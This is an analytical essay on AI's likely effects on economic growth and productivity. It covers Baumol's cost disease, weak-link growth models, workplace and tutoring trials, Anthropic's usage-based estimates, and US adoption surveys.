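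The estimates for each industry come from a formula much like Acemoglu's, with an assumed gain of 30 percent on each exposed task. In the 2025 presentation, adoption after ten years was 23 percent in the low scenario, as in Acemoglu's forecast, and 40 percent in the high one. The model also includes what industries buy from one another, so cheaper legal services lower costs for the builders and hospitals that use them.

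The 0.9-point figure is the top of a range and depends on these inputs. The main estimates in the 2024 paper version of *Miracle or Myth?* ran from 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. The higher figure shows that a gain of several percent can remain after the Baumol effect in a model with realistic differences between industries, but it isn't a forecast that holds regardless of what happens in slow industries.

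The standard account of Baumol's effect can also be too gloomy about services that other businesses buy as inputs, a common objection according to *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*. If a slow-improving service such as equipment maintenance becomes 1 percent more productive, the factories that buy it benefit from that gain in addition to their own. Moving workers into such a service therefore doesn't hold back growth in the same way as moving them into one that only households buy. The objection is weaker for childcare, which families buy directly, and doesn't apply to a service that never improves.

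### Weak links and infinite software

The two-sector model groups jobs by what people buy, but the same logic applies to the tasks within a single product. A house needs plans, permits, bricks and wiring, and an architect who works a thousand times faster won't get it finished much sooner if the electrician is busy until June. Economists call the electrician's job a weak link, meaning an essential task that is hard to improve and therefore limits total output. The best-known illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals known as O-rings failed in the cold.

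Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model of economic growth around weak links. To introduce it, they ask what would happen if software became unlimited and free. If tasks with a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, GDP becomes

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other output is 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. The gain would be 0.9 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, the paper's preferred value, and 6 percent at 0.75.

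The 2 percent is roughly the size of the publishing industry, which includes software companies. It leaves out programmers who work for banks, carmakers and hospitals, so AI that writes code could affect a larger share of GDP. The calculation also assumes that people would use the free software only for what software does now.

Jones and Tonetti then extend the calculation to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. They put it at a third of GDP, or half of what employers pay workers. Making this work infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 19 percent when the elasticity is 0.3.

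A later article by Jones reaches the same result for a larger share of the economy. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports that AI that replaced all cognitive labour, here counted as half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives this figure at an elasticity of 0.2. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical Bayesian Investor post about the model, reports that the version it discusses uses that value.

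But the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, so the people whom AI replaces produce nothing elsewhere. If labour and equipment in the two-sector economy above can move freely into the remaining work, the 19 percent gain becomes 78 percent when cognitive work is a third of GDP and the elasticity is 0.3. When cognitive work is half of GDP and the elasticity is 0.2, the gain is 138 percent. The actual gain is probably between what we would see with no movement and with free movement. A lawyer can't become an electrician in a month, but over twenty years many people would retrain, and young people would choose different careers.

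The 19 percent figure illustrates weak links well, but it is a poor estimate of what full automation of cognitive work would eventually do. This problem matters less for the gains of a few percent that most forecasters expect this decade, because they require far fewer people to change jobs.

### Two simulated futures

In the main model by Jones and Tonetti, the set of automated tasks changes over time as companies switch tasks from people to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, because the machines keep improving much faster than people do.

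Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the slower-improving tasks left to people would have limited output.

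In the model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to better machines and further automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model under two scenarios. In the first, the historical pattern for private business continues. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

If past trends continue, growth rises very slowly, from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075. In his May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones shows GDP per person 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 percent above it by 2060. The 2060 figure was 13 percent in the March version of the paper.

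In the slides' computer-industry scenario, growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040. The March version had 6.1 percent for 2030 and 9.6 percent for 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year. In the slower scenario, whether such tasks exist makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

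Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes, not forecasts, and expect the real path to mix both. In the essay with the same title as his slides, Jones concludes that growth can accelerate greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. As an example, he notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

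The 4 percent by 2040 also leaves out part of AI's contribution, because it is measured against a trend that has depended on continual automation. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines and computers all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate, and Jones suggests that they may have kept it from falling. AI could do the same, in which case GDP would be several percent higher than without AI, even though growth would look normal.

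The historical estimates behind the model are fragile. To estimate the share of tasks done by machines in each decade, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when each was automated. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their argument about weak links would still hold, but the dates in the simulations would be much harder to defend.

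### What will AI reach?

Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably do for at least several more decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, and running a kindergarten classroom. But the *Bayesian Investor* post predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires, because robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

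The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model and thinks it would produce very fast growth under more optimistic assumptions about automation. Once machines can do all the essential work, growth is limited by things like energy supply instead of human labour.

The post's main evidence is that AI has been improving rapidly on tests of cognitive work. It argues that the trend will extend to physical tasks because robot software can now learn in a general way and the remaining hardware problems are mostly ordinary engineering. That may be right, but progress on cognitive tests doesn't show how soon a robot could safely lift a patient, or what that would cost. Parents might also prefer a human teacher even if a robot could do the job.

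In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects more broadly that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that holds back the whole economy is expensive, so companies have a strong reason to direct research at it. The model also has no separate category for AI research that improves AI, and no digital workers that companies could add by buying more computers. Coey admits that these extensions are much easier to suggest than to build into a working model.

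Other economists have built models in which slow sectors need not hold back growth for long. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investment flows towards those with the least data, so machines catch up where they are weakest. Automation then spreads fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. Neither model shows that automation will spread that fast to cleaning or childcare.

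Coey (2025) argues that which sectors AI reaches, and how much it changes them, matters far more than Baumol's cost disease. The two-sector economy supports this. Suppose that AI doubles output per hour in its part of the economy and σ is 0.5. If that part makes up 80 percent of spending instead of 60, the total gain is 71 percent instead of 47. Keeping the share at 60 percent and raising σ to 1, which removes the cost disease, increases the gain only to 52 percent. If AI improves output per hour by 10 percent instead, the larger share raises the total gain from 5.8 to 7.9 percent, while raising σ to 1 adds less than a tenth of a point.

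In one of the OECD presentation's scenarios, AI combined with robots also improves physical work. The total gain is larger than in the main scenarios, even though demand is inelastic and workers can't move between industries.

Coey also warns that slow growth doesn't prove little has changed. In the essay's example, an economy makes only houses and computer code, people want them in equal numbers, and only coding improves. Workers gradually move from coding to building until nearly everyone is a builder. Growth then falls to zero, but people have twice as many houses as before. If people can substitute one good for the other more easily, output can rise further before growth stops. An economy that stopped growing at 6.25 times its current output would be a textbook case of cost disease, but also much richer than any country is today.

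### Evidence on substitution

The value of σ hardly affects gains of a few percent, but it greatly affects how large the gains can get. No one has directly estimated σ for the choice between work that AI improves and work that it doesn't, so economists rely on estimates for related choices.

Jones and Tonetti use studies of how readily firms replace workers with machines: a review of many earlier estimates, with an average elasticity of 0.3, and two newer studies, with values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that these figures are upper limits for their σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, because firms can use machines for additional tasks when wages rise. This makes labour and capital look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

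The share of US business income that went to the owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over that period, so a falling share is what an elasticity of substitution below 1 would predict.

This evidence is a weaker guide to the exact value of the elasticity, σ, than it looks. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1,000 and people used computers for the same tasks throughout, a σ of 0.3 would have cut computing's share of the economy by more than 99 percent. The share actually fell by about 30 percent, so either σ is much closer to 1 or people found many new uses for computers. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that people found new uses. If AI follows the same pattern, its share of the economy won't collapse as it gets cheaper, because people will keep finding more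 work for it.

Duernecker and colleagues found that households treat goods and services as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Within services, however, those with above-average productivity growth and those with below-average growth were substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. This held both in a survey of household spending and in data for the whole economy. People buy more slow-improving services as they get richer, but they switch towards faster-improving ones when the slow-improving ones become too expensive.

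This helps an economy in which AI mainly improves services. If σ were 1.5 in the two-sector example, doubling output per hour in the improving sector would raise the total by 56 percent, slightly more than the 52 percent with no change in shares. Duernecker and colleagues also expect the drag on productivity to be smaller than in the past, partly because goods production has already shrunk to a fifth of the economy and little is left to move out of it.

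The two groups of services are very broad, though, and some services in them are much easier to replace than others. Recorded music has replaced much live performance, including the string quartets in Baumol's original example, but there is no comparable substitute for a person watching a two-year-old while the parents are at work.

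## Trials and usage records: what faster tasks show

Every forecast so far has needed an estimate of how much time AI saves on a task. In a controlled trial, researchers give AI to some people and not to others, usually at random, and compare how long each group takes and how well it does. AI companies also have records of what people ask their models to do, and use them to try to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

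### The early trials

The 27 percent saving in Acemoglu's forecast is the average of results from two studies. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave about 450 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 percent less time, and graders preferred their work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents while their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. In the 2023 version that Acemoglu used, agents with the assistant resolved 14 percent more problems an hour, and the less skilled agents gained most.

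Resolving 14 percent more problems an hour means spending 12 percent less time on each. The difference between measuring output per hour and time per problem hardly matters for gains of this size, but it matters a great deal for large ones.

### Newer trials at work

A trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, shows that speeding up one step of a job may barely shorten the whole job. For four weeks in early 2024, the company randomly assigned an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 fairly new customer service agents. The assistant identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that agents with access identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but their chats became only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were just as likely as before to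 come back with the same problem within three days.

The effect was small partly because agents used the suggestions in fewer than three chats out of ten. When they did, they identified the problem about 28 percent faster and finished the chat about 4 percent sooner. Identifying the problem takes around 36 seconds of a chat that lasts almost eight minutes, so even an instant diagnosis would shorten the chat by only about 8 percent. Agents spend much of the remaining time waiting for the customer to reply, dealing with other customers or asking a seller to approve the solution.

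With the assistant, the best-rated fifth of agents saw their ratings fall, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. These agents were handling several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that using the assistant kept them away from each chat for longer.

Trials by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have given mixed results on whether AI speeds up programming, which is often thought to be the work it speeds up most. METR asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent longer, according to METR (2026).

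A second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

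*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It raised the estimated overall speedup from 6 percent to about 20 percent, using assumptions its author deliberately chose to favour high speedups. That would be a substantial gain, but far smaller than the fivefold speedups that usage records suggest.

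METR (2025) thought its first trial gave stronger support to the conclusion that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" than to the conclusion that AI slows developers down. This is a problem for any survey that asks workers how much time AI saves them.

People also differ in how much they gain. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. Those with the model did better on average. Who benefited depended on how well they could question the model and check its answers, not on their grades or prior knowledge, and people who were bad at this gained little or even did worse. The average gain among skilled early users may overstate the gain for everyone else, at least until they have had more practice.

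### From better models to 20 percent growth

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used a trial to forecast that productivity would rise by about 20 percent over the next decade. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that averaged about 26 minutes, such as correcting a report or evaluating contracts. Some worked without AI, and the rest each had one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for good work.

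By Merali's estimate, AI raised basic pay per minute by 81 percent and also improved the quality of the work. Each year of progress in the models went with an 8 percent fall in the time a task took. Merali extended this trend for five years, after which someone with AI would get 2.75 times as much done as someone without it, a gain of 175 percent. Using this gain as the average for the decade, Merali then applied Acemoglu's formula, with 19.9 percent of tasks exposed to AI and a labour share of 57 percent:

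0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

The middle term is wrong because it should be a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done spends 64 percent less time on each task, so the term should be 0.64, which lowers the total gain to 7.2 percent. Measuring the saving in logarithms, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives a total of 11.5 percent.

Merali also left out the share of exposed tasks on which people use AI, in effect assuming that they use it on all of them because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wages. But even a cheap tool can take years to spread, and Acemoglu put this share at 23 percent.

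The 81 percent starting point is doubtful too. In a simple comparison of the two groups, pay rose 50 percent, from $0.98 to $1.47 a minute. The average time fell much less, by 101 to 143 seconds from about 1,600, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

A few very fast workers can raise average pay per minute sharply even when the average time hardly changes. Suppose two people each take 26 minutes over a task with fixed basic pay. With AI, one takes 10 minutes and the other 38. Their average time falls by 8 percent, but their average basic pay per minute rises by 64 percent. Total output depends on their combined time, which falls only from 52 minutes to 48.

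The table shows how the forecast changes with each of these corrections. The last row starts from the larger of the two reductions in average time and keeps the trend of 8 percent a year.

| Size of the gain on each task | AI used on all exposed tasks | On 50% | On 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175%, as in the original calculation | 19.9% | 9.9% | 4.6% |
| 64% cost saving | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 40% cost saving, starting from average times | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

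The trend is uncertain. Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the apparent progress from year to year is the difference between having AI and not having it. Among people who had AI, those whose models were trained with ten times as much computing power took about 6 percent less time, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference.

Other choices make the forecast too low. A forecast for the end of the decade should use the tenth year instead of the fifth, which would raise the figure from 7.2 to 8.6 percent. Participants also had only simple chatbots, which, unlike today's AI agents, couldn't use other software to carry out long tasks.

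The grades suggest that people left much of the better models' ability unused. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models working alone scored above 6 out of 7, while people who used AI scored about 4.3, whether their model was weak or strong. Companies might therefore gain more by handing whole tasks to AI than by giving their staff a better assistant, provided they can tell when the AI makes a mistake.

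### Estimates from usage records

Trials cover only a few kinds of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers far more. Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations with its users and estimated, for each one, how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI typically cut the time by about 80 percent.

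Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It weighted the gain on each task by the task's share of the occupation's working time, which Claude also estimated, and by the occupation's share of all wages. It assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Spread over ten years, the total gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or 1.1 points a year to TFP growth.

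This calculation assumes that everyone adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve. It also implies that AI will affect only a small part of the economy. To add 18 points over ten years, tasks with savings of 80 percent (1.6 in logarithms) would have to account for about 11 percent of all wages.

Anthropic tested whether Claude can estimate how long work takes, using 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual time. The correlation between Claude's estimates and the real times was 0.44, where 1 would mean ranking every task correctly. The developers' own estimates scored 0.50, although they knew much more about the work. This suggests that Claude's estimates of how long programming takes people are reasonable. But the test didn't check estimates of how long the tasks take with Claude's help, which are also needed to calculate the time saved, and Claude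 has no access to what users do after the conversation ends.

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and again got 1.8 points a year. The larger sample contained many rare tasks, and Anthropic chose the cut-off for including them to reproduce the earlier result, so the match isn't independent confirmation. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

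The January report also adjusted for failures by multiplying the saving on each task by Claude's success rate on it. That rate was about 70 percent for the simplest requests in the Claude app and 66 percent for those that required a college education. It was lower for requests through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, falling from around 60 percent for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45 percent for tasks of five hours or more.

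Another adjustment set the elasticity of substitution between the tasks in a job at 0.5 to allow for weak links, such as a teacher's hours in the classroom.

| Extra US labour productivity growth, points a year | Claude app | API |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failed tasks and weak links | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If people could instead shift easily towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, with an elasticity of 1.5, the unadjusted figure would rise to between 2.2 and 2.6 points.

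Even the adjusted figures leave out most of the time lost to failures. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes with Claude, and Claude succeeds two times out of three. Without any adjustment, the worker gets five times as much done. Anthropic's adjustment reduces this to 2.9 times. But if the worker has to start again by hand after every failure, the average time is 32 minutes and the gain is only 1.9 times. If the worker also spends 10 minutes checking each result, the average rises to 42 minutes and the gain falls to 1.4 times.

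Anthropic's milder adjustment makes sense if workers can tell in advance which parts of a task Claude will do well, and use it only for those. In practice, people probably recognise some failures at once and discover others only after an hour of work.

A gain of 1.4 times is within the range that Korinek and colleagues take from field trials and company data. If the tasks in Anthropic's calculation had gains of this size, the 1.8 points a year would fall to between 0.3 and 0.5. That would still add 3 to 5 percent to labour productivity over a decade, if everyone used AI for all of those tasks.

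Success rates may also improve with experience. People who have used Claude for at least six months have a 10 percent higher success rate (Anthropic, March 2026), although people who do badly may be more likely to give up before then. Anthropic began surveying users in April to learn more about the effects outside its own app (Anthropic, June 2026).

Users choose which tasks they bring to an AI, and the firms that adopt it first are often those with the most to gain. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, points out that many forecasts of large gains assume later and less exposed firms will gain in proportion. If each additional use is worth less than the last, these forecasts are too high. Agyekum has designed a test of this using Canadian company records, but has so far tried it only on simulated data.

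### Teaching, care and cleaning

In Anthropic's estimate, the idea that AI barely changes teaching and care work is partly an assumption rather than a finding. Health care delivery, restaurants and construction add little to the total, mainly because few of their tasks appear in the conversations, and a task that doesn't appear counts as zero. Among tasks that do appear, Claude estimated time savings of about 90 percent for health care assistance. In one teaching example, users developed a curriculum in 11 minutes that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

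Trials in which pupils used an AI tutor now provide direct evidence about teaching. They measure how much pupils learn rather than how much time teachers save, and they usually report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Half of the classes used Google's Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The uncertainty range for the gain was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most.

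The teachers in the trial didn't save time in class. They planned the lessons, put pupils in pairs to work with the AI tutor, and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils learned more from the same number of lessons, so teaching became more productive even though each teacher taught no more children. The comparison classes kept their usual lessons, so some of the gain may come from the new lesson format, such as the work in pairs, rather than from the AI.

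A longer trial in Tennessee found a much smaller effect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools over two years. Some year groups used Khan Academy's practice software with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year more than those of pupils in the usual sessions. Earlier studies of the same software without an AI tutor found similar gains, so the tutor may have added nothing.

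One likely reason is that pupils seldom asked for help. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in just 17 percent of sessions that included a wrong answer. Pupils in a Stanford study described by LA School Report used AI tutors even less, averaging about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, when the plan was for two half-hour sessions.

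The software in Tennessee cost about $15 per pupil a year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly four times as much as the software. A school that can't afford tutors could still get a useful gain from the software for little money, but the evidence suggests that the gain comes from regular practice with software, which schools could have had before ChatGPT.

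University students have done better in short experiments. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 students preparing for an exam. In a Harvard experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, physics students learned roughly twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test straight afterwards.

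But students might do worse if they let AI do their thinking for them. Oreopoulos and Low also cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams without it. A version that only gave hints avoided this harm. Fischer and colleagues, however, found that students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues conclude that AI tutoring can improve on ordinary practice software, but only if the lessons help students learn from their mistakes.

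AI might make teaching more productive, but there isn't good evidence of a large and reliable gain. A British trial in the review by Oreopoulos and Low comes closest to showing how AI might save teachers' time. An AI system drafted messages to pupils, and human tutors checked them before sending them. The pupils did at least as well as those whose tutors wrote everything themselves. If checking a message takes less time than writing it, one tutor could help more pupils.

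The forecasts' figure of zero productivity gain for cleaning and hands-on childcare is still an assumption. It is reasonable for AI that only produces text, since a chatbot can't mop a floor or stop a toddler from climbing a bookcase. But it could be too low for the scheduling, record-keeping and training these jobs also involve.

### From saved time to more output

Suppose an analyst spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI cuts this to 5. Checking the AI's work takes another hour, so the analyst saves 4 hours. If half of that time goes into other useful work and the rest into longer breaks, the analyst does 2 hours of extra work, a gain of 5 percent. A trial that measured only the time spent writing reports would have shown a 50 percent saving.

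People may benefit from the time they save even if they don't use it for more work. A teacher who plans lessons faster and gets home earlier is better off, but the school produces no more than before. If the teacher had been planning in unpaid overtime, even the official count of hours might not change.

Even useful extra work can be worth less than the work people were already doing. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may use AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to do by hand, such as an extra chart or a tool they need only once. METR doubts that the gains are this large, partly because its own staff, who knew that people tend to overestimate such gains, gave the lowest figures of any group.

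The next bottleneck may be another person or another part of the job. If the analyst's manager can read only five reports a week, a sixth has to wait. Programmers can write code faster than colleagues can review it, and a home inspector who writes reports in minutes still has to drive to each house. Firms can get around some of these limits by reorganising the work, for example by letting the analyst send routine reports straight to clients, but this takes time and money.

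Finally, there has to be demand for the extra output. Alibaba's customers don't send more complaints when its agents answer faster. If chats take 4 percent less of the agents' time, the company can handle the same complaints with about 4 percent fewer hours. National output then rises only when the company or another employer uses the saved hours to produce something else. Translators, programmers and lawyers may sell more of their work if it becomes cheaper, but a trial that gives everyone a fixed set of tasks can't show how much more people would buy.

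## Surveys, firm records and the delay before output rises

A tool that halves the time a task takes adds nothing to GDP at a company that never uses it. Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked companies whether they use AI, in a survey sent to 1.2 million businesses in rotation. In the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0 percent of companies used it, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to the results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

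Longer comparisons are misleading because the bureau changed its question. At first it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a bakery that writes its advertisements with ChatGPT. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI by that definition rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau started asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent.

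Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, describes another change that followed an executive order. Since October 2026, the bureau has asked companies whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note giving the old name. The overall rate went from 24.6 percent to 24.2 and then 25.0, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

### Who uses AI

Office-based sectors have the highest rates of AI use. In a survey that closed in early May 2026, 39.7 percent of information companies and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance companies used AI, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 19.8 percent for all companies and about 14 percent for retailers. In another set of Census results, quoted by Poets&Quants for Undergrads, the rates were 43.7 percent for information, 37.6 percent for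 professional, scientific and technical services, and 36.0 percent for finance. All three sectors account for a larger share of output than of jobs.

Childcare businesses belong to the health care and social assistance sector, where 25.3 percent of companies used AI in the latest survey, about the national average. Use varies widely within the sector. Kent Applied points out that nursing and residential care facilities use AI about half as often as doctors' offices and other clinics.

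A nursery that writes its newsletter with a chatbot counts as an AI user, just like a software company that writes most of its code with one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 117,000 responses to a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the companies that used AI, 52 percent used it for sales and marketing, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. Adoption in a slow sector may therefore speed up paperwork without changing the service itself.

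Generative AI use differs more between occupations than between sectors. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) survey about 5,000 working-age US adults every quarter. Between August 2025 and May 2026, 79 percent of software developers used generative AI at work, compared with 14 percent of janitors, 11 percent of maids and housekeepers, and 10 percent of licensed practical nurses.

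Receptionists were lower still, at 8 percent, although forecasters usually rate their work as highly exposed. Exposure ratings explain 5 to 53 percent of the differences in use among occupations, depending on the rating. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technical skills, or work under privacy rules that keep them from using AI. A forecast that assumes the same rate of use for all exposed tasks will therefore assign some of the gains to the wrong occupations.

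### Why the adoption figures differ so much

Depending on the survey, AI adoption in the United States is anywhere from 18 to 78 percent.

| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | November 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 45% | May 2026 |
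| Businesses that pay for an AI product | More than 50% | September 2026 |
| Companies whose executives report using AI, weighted by number of employees | 78% | November 2025 |

Suppose a town has nine shops with 5 employees each and a hospital with 255. Only the hospital uses AI, and 60 of its staff work with it. The town's AI adoption rate is then 10 percent when measured by employers, 85 percent when measured by workers whose employer uses AI, and 20 percent when measured by workers who use it themselves.

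In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) thinks differences of this kind explain most of the gap between the surveys. Companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US companies but 56 percent of the jobs, and they are the heaviest users of AI. By October 2026, about 41 percent of them used it, compared with 23 percent of companies with fewer than five employees.

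But weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting the Census Bureau's survey answers by employment raises the adoption rate only from 18 to 32 percent. That is still 46 points below the executives' figure of 78 percent, which comes from almost the same months.

Differences in the questions probably account for much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, and about one respondent in ten doesn't know the answer. The executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics and image processing, and only 54 percent, weighted by employment, worked at companies that used large language models. Allen adds that senior managers may feel pressure to say they use AI. A weakness of the Census survey is that only about 10 percent of companies answered the longer questionnaire.

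The figure of more than half comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses payment records from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software. Payment records are less prone to memory errors than survey answers about habits, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample of US businesses.

Forecasters cannot put any of these rates directly into their formula, because one user may rely on AI all day while another asks it a question once a week.

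### How much they use it

In November 2025, 41 percent of US workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it every day of the previous week. Bick and colleagues call its adoption "widespread but shallow". They also asked people which of their main work tasks they used AI for. Among the people who do a given task, the share using AI for it was above half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks and above 70 percent in none.

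The share of workers who use AI rose from 31 percent in November 2024 to 45 percent in May 2026, while the average user's weekly hours with it stayed flat. Experienced users may still be spending more time with it, because new users usually start with a few simple tasks and lower the average. Hours are also becoming a poorer measure of use, because a programmer can spend ten minutes giving instructions to an AI agent that then works for the rest of the afternoon.

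Companies have been just as cautious. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of companies that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Two thirds use it only to help employees with tasks. About 10 percent have given it a task that an employee used to do, according to national figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*.

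### What executives report

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their companies (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026). The executives chose one of five answers about the effect on sales per employee over the past three years, from an increase of more than 5 percent to a decrease of more than 5 percent.

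About 69 percent of the companies used AI, but 89 percent of executives saw no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29 percent in three years, counting a small change as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. In Britain, the gain was 0.8 percent in information and communications and 0.5 percent in professional and scientific services.

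The executives expect much larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4 percent across the four countries and 2.3 percent in the United States. The lower figure is twice the TFP gain that Acemoglu forecasts for a decade, although sales per employee can also rise because of new equipment.

The 1.4 percent figure depends heavily on the value chosen for a large change. About 12 percent of executives expect a gain of more than 5 percent. If their companies gained 15 percent on average instead of the assumed 7.5, the overall gain would be more than 2 percent. The survey data can't show which average is closer because the top answer has no upper limit.

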